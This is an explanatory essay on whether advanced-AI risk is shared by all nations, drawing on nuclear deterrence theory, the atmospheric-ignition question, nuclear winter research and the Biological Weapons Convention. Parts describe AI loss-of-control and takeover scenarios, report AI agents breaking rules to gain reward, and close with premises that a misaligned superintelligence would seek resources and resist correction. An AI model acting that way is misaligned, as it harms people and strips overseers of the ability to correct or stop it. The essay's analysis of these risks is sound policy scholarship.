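# Is the risk from advanced AI shared by all nations, and what would that mean for arms races and deterrence?

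## Indiscriminate dangers and the logic of nuclear deterrence

An indiscriminate danger harms all states, including the state that caused it. Most weapons don't do this. A missile harms the country it hits and spares the country that fired it, which is why governments care so much about who owns missiles. Some researchers think very advanced artificial intelligence would be different, because if people lost control of it, the country that built it would suffer along with its rivals. This raises the question of whether it matters who has a technology that would ruin every country.

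Whether all nations share the risk from advanced AI affects how a government should think about a race to build it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third, they argue, is new. A government that fears only a rival's victory has a reason to speed up, but one that fears loss of control has a reason to want every country, including its own, to slow down.

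Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing a rival that it would fail or do the rival more harm than good. Much of the theory developed around nuclear weapons, and its assumptions about those weapons may not hold for advanced AI.

### How nuclear deterrence works

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguishes two uses of armed force. An army can take or hold something by brute strength, whatever the enemy wants. It can also hurt people, or threaten to, so that they choose to do what it wants. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on this power to hurt, and it works only if the harm depends on what the victim does. The victim must know which act will bring on the harm and believe that holding back will avert it. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. Deterrence also needs an opponent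 who can weigh the harm. A driver who noses into a crossing is counting on the other driver to value his own car, and Schelling remarks that the same threat fails against an unmanned vehicle.

For most of history, a state had to win before it could hurt its enemy on a grand scale. In the First World War, the Allies could not bring decisive suffering to German civilians until they had beaten the German army. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy its enemy's cities within hours, without first defeating the forces that guard them. Schelling argues that what changed was the speed of destruction and the losing side's ability to inflict it too. He points out that the United States could probably have exterminated the population of a defenceless Japan in 1945 without atomic bombs, given enough time and persistence.

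Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out might be suicidal. In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that the damage to the threatener need not matter much, provided the other side expects him to go through with it. He gives the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and they think he would set it off. A responsible government has a harder time seeming so reckless, so Schelling advises making it very damaging or impossible to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it.

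Belief is no use, however, if the weapons do not survive to carry out the threat. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, attacked the comfortable view that two nuclear powers deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would suffice to deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in heavily protected shelters, the chance of any one surviving the attack would be about one in a million. What deters is the ability to strike second, and he listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear:

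- It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents.
- It must survive the enemy's attack.
- Its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and to pass on the order.
- It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
- It must get through the enemy's air defences.
- It must destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

An attacker can look for the hurdle a force is least able to clear. The number of bombs on each side is therefore a poor guide to whether either can deter the other.

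American policy turned this requirement into a standard. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He said that the alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He defined the danger, a first-strike capability, as the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he wrote that the same forces had to prevent both a surprise attack and Soviet escalation of a local war into a general nuclear one.

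Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union had essentially the same need for an assured-destruction force as the United States. He expected Moscow to enlarge its force if American missile defences threatened to weaken it.

Possession is central to nuclear deterrence because the owner of the weapons chooses the target and decides whether to fire. A state without nuclear weapons can suffer a nuclear strike but cannot answer in kind, and Wohlstetter argued that a state whose weapons are all exposed to attack is hardly better off. McNamara concluded that the United States must never let another country acquire a first-strike capability against it, because the United States would then lose its own ability to deter.

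Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), a nuclear attack would ruin both countries, as an indiscriminate danger would, but the attacker's ruin would come from retaliation by the victim's surviving forces. An attacker that could destroy those forces, or frighten their commanders into holding fire, would escape it. Disarming a rival would gain a country nothing against an indiscriminate danger, because the harm does not come from the rival's response.

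### Reach, builder-independence and intent-independence

Calling a danger "indiscriminate" combines three separate claims: it harms every state (*reach*), it is equally likely whoever builds the technology (*builder-independence*), and it can occur without anyone deciding to attack (*intent-independence*).

A danger can satisfy one of these and fail another. A meltdown at a nuclear power station beside a border would contaminate both countries and could happen without anyone intending it, so at the scale of two neighbours the danger has reach and intent-independence. It lacks builder-independence because a careless operator is more likely to cause a meltdown than a careful one, which gives the neighbouring country good reason to care who runs the plant.

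The table shows how each claim applies to three dangers. Nuclear winter is the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war.

| Danger | Reach | Builder-independence | Intent-independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nuclear strike | No. The blast hits the target country; the attacker suffers if someone retaliates. | No. The odds depend on who owns the weapons and what they want. | No. Someone has to order the launch, even if a false alarm prompts the order. |
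| Nuclear winter | Yes, if the fires send up enough soot. | Partly. The soot acts the same way whoever owned the bombs, but the odds of war depend on the owners. | No. Someone has to start the war, though nobody has to aim the cooling. |
| AI beyond human control (hypothetical) | **In dispute.** Would the harm cross every border? | **In dispute.** Would a more careful builder be less likely to lose control? | **In dispute.** Could it happen by accident, or would someone have to release the AI on purpose? |

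The three claims weaken the logic of deterrence to different degrees. Reach alone weakens it less than one might expect, because a threat to ruin everybody can in principle deter if people believe it. The police kept their distance from Conrad's chemist even though his explosion would have killed him too. Intent-independence weakens deterrence more. If a catastrophe can happen without anyone choosing it, no government can promise to withhold it in return for good behaviour, and there is no decision for a rival's threat of retaliation to influence. A threat could still influence the earlier decision to build the technology, but that is a different act to deter.

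Whether the risk is the same no matter who builds advanced AI bears most directly on who should have it. Suppose that one country would lose control of its AI one time in ten and another one time in two, and that the result would be equally terrible everywhere. Every government, including the less careful one, should then prefer that the more careful country build it first. Showing that a catastrophe would be worldwide is therefore not enough to show that the builder's identity is irrelevant.

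### Superintelligence and control over it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of mental work. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a theoretical possibility for now and distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They worry that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that helps to design better AI could speed up its own improvement, a process called an intelligence explosion. They acknowledge that sceptics expect slow procurement and production to hold back such change.

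Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a system partly by rewarding what it does, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system may also collect the reward in ways its trainers never wanted. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The case for intent-independence rests on the idea that a misaligned superintelligence could harm people without hating them. The paper quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with the manager of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill while bearing ants no malice.

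Successful alignment does not remove the danger for other countries. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests. If a superintelligence faithfully served one government, that government could use it against chosen targets, as it could a traditional weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its definition does not specify how far the harm would spread, so any claim about the reach of a loss of control needs a separate argument. Proposed scenarios differ in severity and extent, and experts disagree about how likely they are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people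 passively give up control and cases in which AI systems undermine it. It also allows that people might cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. It reports evidence of some of the component abilities in current systems, which is weaker than evidence that these systems could cause a full loss of control.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to dominate all the others. In nuclear terms, it might mean that no other state still met McNamara's standard. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they also cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage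 more strictly, as the ability to prevail across all levers of power indefinitely, and expresses doubt that this is possible. Foreign governments might still act out of fear that a rival will achieve it.

### Two games of restraint

Game theorists use simple models, called games, to study situations in which each party's result depends on both parties' choices. Two of these games recur in arguments about arms races.

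In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Two bakeries on one street, for example, might each be deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, each makes £1,000 a week. Opening costs £100 in extra wages, and a bakery that opens alone takes £200 of profit from its neighbour, so it makes £1,100 and the neighbour makes £800. If both open, neither gains customers but both pay the extra wages, so each makes £900. Each bakery therefore makes £100 more by opening, whether or not its neighbour opens. So both open, and each makes £100 less than if both had stayed shut.

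A stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Suppose, for example, that two friends each put £100 into a savings club, which lends the money out until December. If both wait, each gets £110. If one asks for the money early, the club has to call in its loans at a loss, so that friend gets £100 and the one who waits gets £50. If both ask early, each gets £75. Because £110 is more than £100, neither friend gains by withdrawing while the other waits, and the only reason to withdraw is fear that the other will.

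Whether a friend should wait depends on the probability, *p*, that the other will wait. Waiting brings 110*p* + 50(1 − *p*) pounds on average, and asking early brings 100*p* + 75(1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Some authors call the stag hunt a trust dilemma for this reason, and a credible reassurance can be enough to solve it. Reassurance alone cannot keep the bakers closed, because each earns £100 more by opening, even when certain that the neighbour will stay shut. Keeping them closed requires changing the profits, for example with a fine of more than £100 for trading on a Sunday.

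## Earlier weapons that threatened every country, their owners included

Some earlier weapons might also have ruined the countries that owned them. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb would burn up the atmosphere. In the 1980s, climate scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could starve the side that started it. Biological weapons may spread disease back to the people who release them. These dangers differed in how real they were and how evenly countries shared them.

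### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists at Berkeley, California, were studying whether an atomic bomb was possible. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. One of the physicists, Edward Teller, was already interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei. According to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Teller asked what a fission bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat might start fusion in the next layer of air, and so on around the world.

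If a nuclear bomb had ignited the atmosphere, the fire would have reached every country, so it is hard to think of a more evenly shared danger. A German bomb would have carried the same risk as an American bomb of equal power. Someone had to set the bomb off, but nobody had to intend harm, since a test in an empty desert would have been enough.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, about the risk that an atomic bomb could end the human race. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, puts it a year later. Compton afterwards told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of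 the Nazis" than to run that risk. Yet, on Ball's account, the two men chose to continue the work while they calculated the risk, because German scientists might be building a bomb too.

The decision was less contradictory than it sounds, because only exploding a bomb could ignite the air, not designing one. The first test, called Trinity, did not take place until July 1945, so the project had time to investigate the risk first.

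Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, quickly found that ignition was very unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out a full calculation in a secret report, LA-602. A fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The energy comes from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the two rates at each temperature and called the ratio the safety factor:

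safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the ratio stays above 1, the fire dies out. Where the physicists were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they based the rate on the full geometric size of the nuclei. Even then, the ratio never fell below about 1.6. In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein reads the report as placing that minimum at many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit. Wiescher and Langanke say a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. A larger fireball would not have helped the fire spread, because X-rays would then collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

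Konopinski and his colleagues still allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. They finished their report in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. At the time of the test, the scientists had Bethe's estimates and other theoretical work, but Wiescher and Langanke stress that nobody had yet measured the fusion rates, so nobody could strictly rule out ignition. Time magazine reported that Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", but decades later he called it impossible. Wellerstein suspects that by then Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

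The best-known figure for the risk of catastrophe from the bomb tests is probably worthless. In 1959, Buck reported that Compton would not have gone ahead with the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in LA-602 for such a probability. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future.

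If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept a large risk. One way to judge such a risk is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die, as Kent does for later physics experiments. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Most of the people at risk lived in countries that had no say in the project and did not know it existed. Kent also compares catastrophic risks with regulators' limits on radiation hazards. He finds that consistency with those limits would require a chance of catastrophe no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even on assumptions that tolerate a lot of risk and give no weight to future generations.

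Nobody found out whether fear of the fire would have stopped the project, because the calculations largely removed that fear first. The weapons scientists kept checking as their bombs grew. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the sea. According to Wellerstein, the sea would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the weapon would need a yield of 200 million megatons.

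German leaders had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and did not get a clear answer. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling over a glowing star. But Ball reports that German physicists pursued the bomb without much conviction because they doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. Leaders on both sides had heard that the weapon might destroy everyone, and neither side gave it up for that reason. The case is weak evidence about how governments treat a shared catastrophe that their experts consider likely, because the American experts soon stopped considering this one likely. It is better evidence about how people act before they have an answer, since fear of a rival kept the work going while the question was still open.

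### How a nuclear war could cause a famine

Further study did not rule out nuclear winter in the same way. The danger depends above all on how high the smoke rises. A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres, which may merge into a firestorm with a tall column of rising air if there is enough fuel and the weather is favourable. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes what happens next. Soot that stays in the troposphere, the layer of air in which weather occurs, rains out or settles within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere above can remain for years. Sunlight warms the dark particles and the air around them, which then rises further. Less light reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, letting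 in more ultraviolet light. Crops would fail because of cold, dim light and changes in rainfall, including in countries where no bomb had fallen.

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. The paper, usually called TTAPS after their initials, made the idea famous. Using a model that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, they estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that about 100 megatons, a small fraction of the superpowers' arsenals, might cause months of freezing weather on land, even in summer, if the bombs exploded over major cities.

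A single-column model leaves out the heat that winds carry from the oceans to the land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider included that heat in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) and found milder cooling, which some people began to call a "nuclear autumn". They considered the most apocalyptic predictions very improbable but still expected serious harm to agriculture. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, judges that the large international studies of the 1980s also softened the most extreme forecasts of freezing but supported the view that a superpower war would have catastrophic effects on the whole planet.

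From 2007, university and civilian government scientists returned to the question with newer climate models and began to study smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues extended this work to food supplies. They simulated the climate with six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere, estimated how far crops and fisheries would decline, and calculated how many people each country could feed if international trade stopped. The table gives four of their scenarios.

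| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row of the table, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill. The damage is widespread but uneven. Cooling cuts harvests most in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most nuclear-armed states lie. Australia and New Zealand fare best, partly because they are in the southern hemisphere and grow a lot of wheat relative to their populations, although Xia and colleagues expect them to face an influx of refugees. Some distant bystanders would therefore be safer than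 the countries that own the weapons, including the attacker.

The estimates of famine also depend on how people would respond. Xia and colleagues did not model farmers switching to hardier crops or governments turning to unusual foods such as seaweed, either of which could reduce deaths. But they also assumed that each country would share its remaining food efficiently, which a country recovering from a nuclear war might not manage.

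The sharpest dispute is over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which Xia and colleagues took as a starting point. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. Earlier studies had mostly assumed the amount of soot, but Reisner's group also modelled the fire, using a suburb of Atlanta as their test site. Most of the simulated soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they concluded that significant global cooling was very unlikely. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that an American suburb contains too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city, and that the simulated fire had been too weak and too brief to become a firestorm. Reisner's group answered that adding more fuel would not change their conclusion.

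Ross attributes much of this quarrel to where people work. University scientists tend to find severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He openly sides with the university scientists and complains that the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with them. This seems to explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, one of those weapons laboratories, found that simulated smoke stayed low when there was little fuel, but rose high enough to cool the climate when the fuel was densely packed. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what is in the cities, which researchers could measure.

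At Congress's request, the National Academies published an independent review in June 2025. The committee ran no climate models of its own and excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for later researchers to use, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Some older studies had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought about half was more likely. It found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns or how much soot rain would wash out. It concluded that the uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how people would respond, and that it accumulates at each step from explosion to famine. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that large amounts of high-altitude soot would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether that much would get there.

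Researchers are fairly sure how far a nuclear winter would spread if enough soot rose high enough, but not how likely a given war is to cause one. A government therefore cannot rely on the prospect of cooling to restrain its enemy, or safely assume that its own attack would not cause it.

### Self-deterrence

Self-deterrence is restraint that comes from the harm a weapon would do to its user even without retaliation. Sagan set out the case in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* at about the same time as the *Science* paper. He argued that smoke from burning cities would ruin a superpower even if it destroyed every enemy missile before launch, which would count as victory under the usual logic of mutual assured destruction. He placed the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and urged the superpowers to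 cut their arsenals below it.

If he was right, a country could be safe from an all-out attack without having any forces that could survive one, because the attack itself would bring the penalty. Wohlstetter's hurdles for a retaliating force would not apply. But the prospect of nuclear winter could restrain an attacker only if the attacker believed in it beforehand. Governments can display their missiles to a doubtful rival, but they have no way to demonstrate nuclear winter on a small scale. Uncertainty therefore had a strategic importance that it lacks in most scientific disputes. Teller, by then associated with Livermore, did not deny that cooling might occur. According to Ross, Teller argued that there were too many uncertainties to know, and called Sagan a "propagandizer".

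Sagan also recognised that if catastrophe began at a threshold, an attacker could try to stay below it by using fewer or smaller weapons and aiming at missile silos in open country, where there is less to burn. The prospect of nuclear winter might then change the choice of weapons without making war less likely. Wohlstetter reached a similar conclusion in *Between an Unfree World and None* (1985). He had long doubted threats to destroy cities, and he thought nuclear winter made them even less believable and strengthened the case for accurate weapons that could destroy military targets with less damage to their surroundings.

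Fear of nuclear winter might also discourage retaliation. A country whose missile silos had just been hit, but whose farmland remained usable, might hesitate to burn enemy cities if the smoke would ruin its own harvest. An aggressor who expected that hesitation would have less reason to fear retaliation, so the prospect of nuclear winter could weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it.

Robock and Toon revived Sagan's argument in 2012 under the name "self-assured destruction". They argued that even the smaller American and Russian arsenals planned under the New START treaty could produce a nuclear winter, so an attack by either country could be suicidal. They also warned that a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs could bring temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age. Ross finds that the idea underlies much of the later climate research. Self-deterrence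 adds least under mutual assured destruction, because retaliation already makes an attack suicidal. It matters mainly when an attacker thinks it can escape retaliation, or when its victim has no nuclear weapons.

Seth Baum (2015), in *Winter-safe deterrence*, looked for a way to keep deterrence without endangering bystanders. He estimated that the world could have about 50 nuclear weapons without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. Governments would be unlikely to disarm that far if it left them without a deterrent, so he looked for other weapons that could threaten comparable harm. His most promising candidates included neutron bombs exploded at altitude, electromagnetic weapons and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Critics objected strongly to the biological option, which would undermine an existing international ban. The replacement weapons would also have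 to frighten rivals enough to deter them, and nuclear-armed states have spent decades persuading each other to fear nuclear weapons.

### What governments did about nuclear winter

American leaders noticed the theory but did not adopt Sagan's policy. In a newspaper interview in 1985, President Reagan recalled the summer snow that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century, and wondered what a full nuclear exchange would do. In a report to Congress that year, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, acknowledged that nuclear war might have serious climatic effects. He concluded that the United States should continue to modernise its deterrent and develop missile defences, as the administration already planned to do. Lawrence Badash, in his history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that the theory changed American strategy.

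The evidence that nuclear winter research had an effect in Moscow is somewhat better, though most of it dates from after the events. Soviet scientists ran their own simulations in the 1980s and discussed them with American colleagues. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev said that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was well placed to know his own motives, but he was also dealing with an expensive arms race, a failing economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. Looking back, he may have favored the explanation that reflected best on him.

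The size of the arsenals offers little evidence that research on nuclear winter had a large effect. The American stockpile peaked in the 1960s, long before that research, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for about three years after the *Science* paper. The world total then fell from roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, but much of the decline came as the Cold War ended. Governments trying to make nuclear winter impossible would have cut much further, since even today's total is several times Sagan's upper threshold and more than 200 times Baum's limit.

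Countries without nuclear weapons have responded more strongly, which makes sense because they would suffer the same famine without having any say in the decision. Many of them negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted at the United Nations in 2017. Ross lists the prospect of worldwide climatic disruption among the signatories' important reasons for signing. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and almost all of them are modernising or enlarging their arsenals.

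In December 2024, the General Assembly also set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war (UN disarmament office, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The last such UN study was in 1988. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, says that 144 countries, including China, voted for the new panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Its 21 members are due to report in 2027. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and now helps to lead the panel, told The Japan Times that he hopes its science will influence the nuclear states. Sagan had the same hope more than forty years ago, and those states have so far done little to encourage it.

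### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

Of the three cases, biological weapons produced the boldest act of restraint and the most flagrant breach. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon committed the United States to giving up biological warfare without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said the country would destroy its stocks of biological agents and confine its research to defensive work, such as vaccines. A few months later, he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

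Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Smallpox or plague could pose that danger to every country, because both can spread from person to person across any border. But most of the American arsenal consisted of agents such as anthrax and tularaemia, which rarely or never spread between people. A cloud of anthrax could drift back over the troops who released it, but it was unlikely to start a worldwide epidemic.

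Other considerations made the weapons easier to give up. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes how Nixon's advisers weighed the weapons' military value against the political gains from renouncing them. The weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a major attack. Germ weapons were also a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. A rich nuclear power had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them, and would have found that harder while it kept its own. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On this evidence, the United States would have done better without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Concern about uncontrollable epidemics probably helped, but it did not have to outweigh any great military advantage.

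The renunciation revived negotiations over a treaty. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the ban also cover chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them.

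The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States could each veto any action. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and a laboratory needs only a small sample to start again. Western governments accepted the lack of inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so cheating would bring little advantage. That was a reasonable view of their own situation, but Moscow did not necessarily share it.

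The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the convention and one of the three governments responsible for administering it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), trace the expansion to the early 1970s, when leading scientists persuaded Soviet leaders that the country had fallen behind in molecular biology. Part of the work took place under Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It included work on smallpox and plague, diseases that might have spread back to the Soviet population.

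The danger of infecting their own country evidently did not stop Soviet planners from making such weapons. They may have expected distance and vaccination to protect them. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the eradication of smallpox had made the virus more attractive as a weapon, because other countries stopped vaccinating against it. If a state can immunise its own people, part of the shared danger becomes a danger only to others. The protection would have been incomplete, but an attacker might still have thought it good enough. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war with the United States, so nobody can tell whether fear of an epidemic would have restrained it in one.

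The programme killed Soviet citizens. In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind from a military laboratory, in line with the wind on a single day. The accident gave Soviet leaders direct evidence that their weapons could harm their own people, but the programme went on through the 1980s. It began to break down after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued in violation of the convention.

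What could have stopped the Soviet Union from cheating depends on why it cheated. If its leaders saw American restraint as an opportunity, they were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty or a smaller military advantage from cheating would have changed their minds. If they cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating, their situation was closer to a stag hunt, and inspections might have helped by showing them they were wrong. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found evidence of both motives. Alibek said officials assumed that the United States had kept a secret programme, and that he had believed it himself. In December 1991, he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites and saw no sign of one, and he left for the United States the following year.

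## The view that every country loses, whoever builds the AI

A government that planned to spread smallpox could vaccinate its own people first. Some researchers think a country that lost control of a superintelligence would have no such protection for its people, who would suffer along with everyone else.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on artificial intelligence, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn that AI systems might take control from people. "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," he told CNN, and he thought the same of an AI takeover, as reported in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says*. Because "we're all in the same boat", he said, China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement. In a PBS NewsHour interview by Bennett and Cuevas, he said that a takeover would threaten the Chinese, the Americans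 and the Europeans alike. He chose to talk about this danger, rather than fake news or lost jobs, partly because he thought countries could work together on it.

The comparison with nuclear war fits the result of an AI takeover better than its cause, because the takeover Hinton feared could happen without anyone ordering an attack or retaliating.

Hinton did not expect the shared danger alone to stop anyone from developing AI. In the CNN interview, he said he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI research because Chinese researchers would carry on if Americans stopped, and a pause would be hard to check. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton told a conference the same week that competition between companies and between countries made further development inevitable. According to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the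 Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, by 2026 he rejected the argument that the West must keep building more powerful AI so that China does not overtake it. These positions are compatible, because a person can expect countries to race and still think their reason for racing is bad.

Researchers in rival countries at least share the worry that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023, ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did professors at Tsinghua University, a Russian AI researcher and Alan Robock, who studies nuclear winter. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also signed. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes a paper in which he warns that the hidden danger of human extinction is growing daily. But the heads of OpenAI,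 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement too and kept building more powerful systems. People can agree that AI might kill everyone and still believe the odds are better if they build it themselves.

### The argument in four premises

To show that the builder makes no difference, its supporters need a longer argument. It has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
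2. A misaligned superintelligence would seek resources and resist correction.
3. No border or alliance would contain it.
4. None of this depends on the builder's flag or motives.
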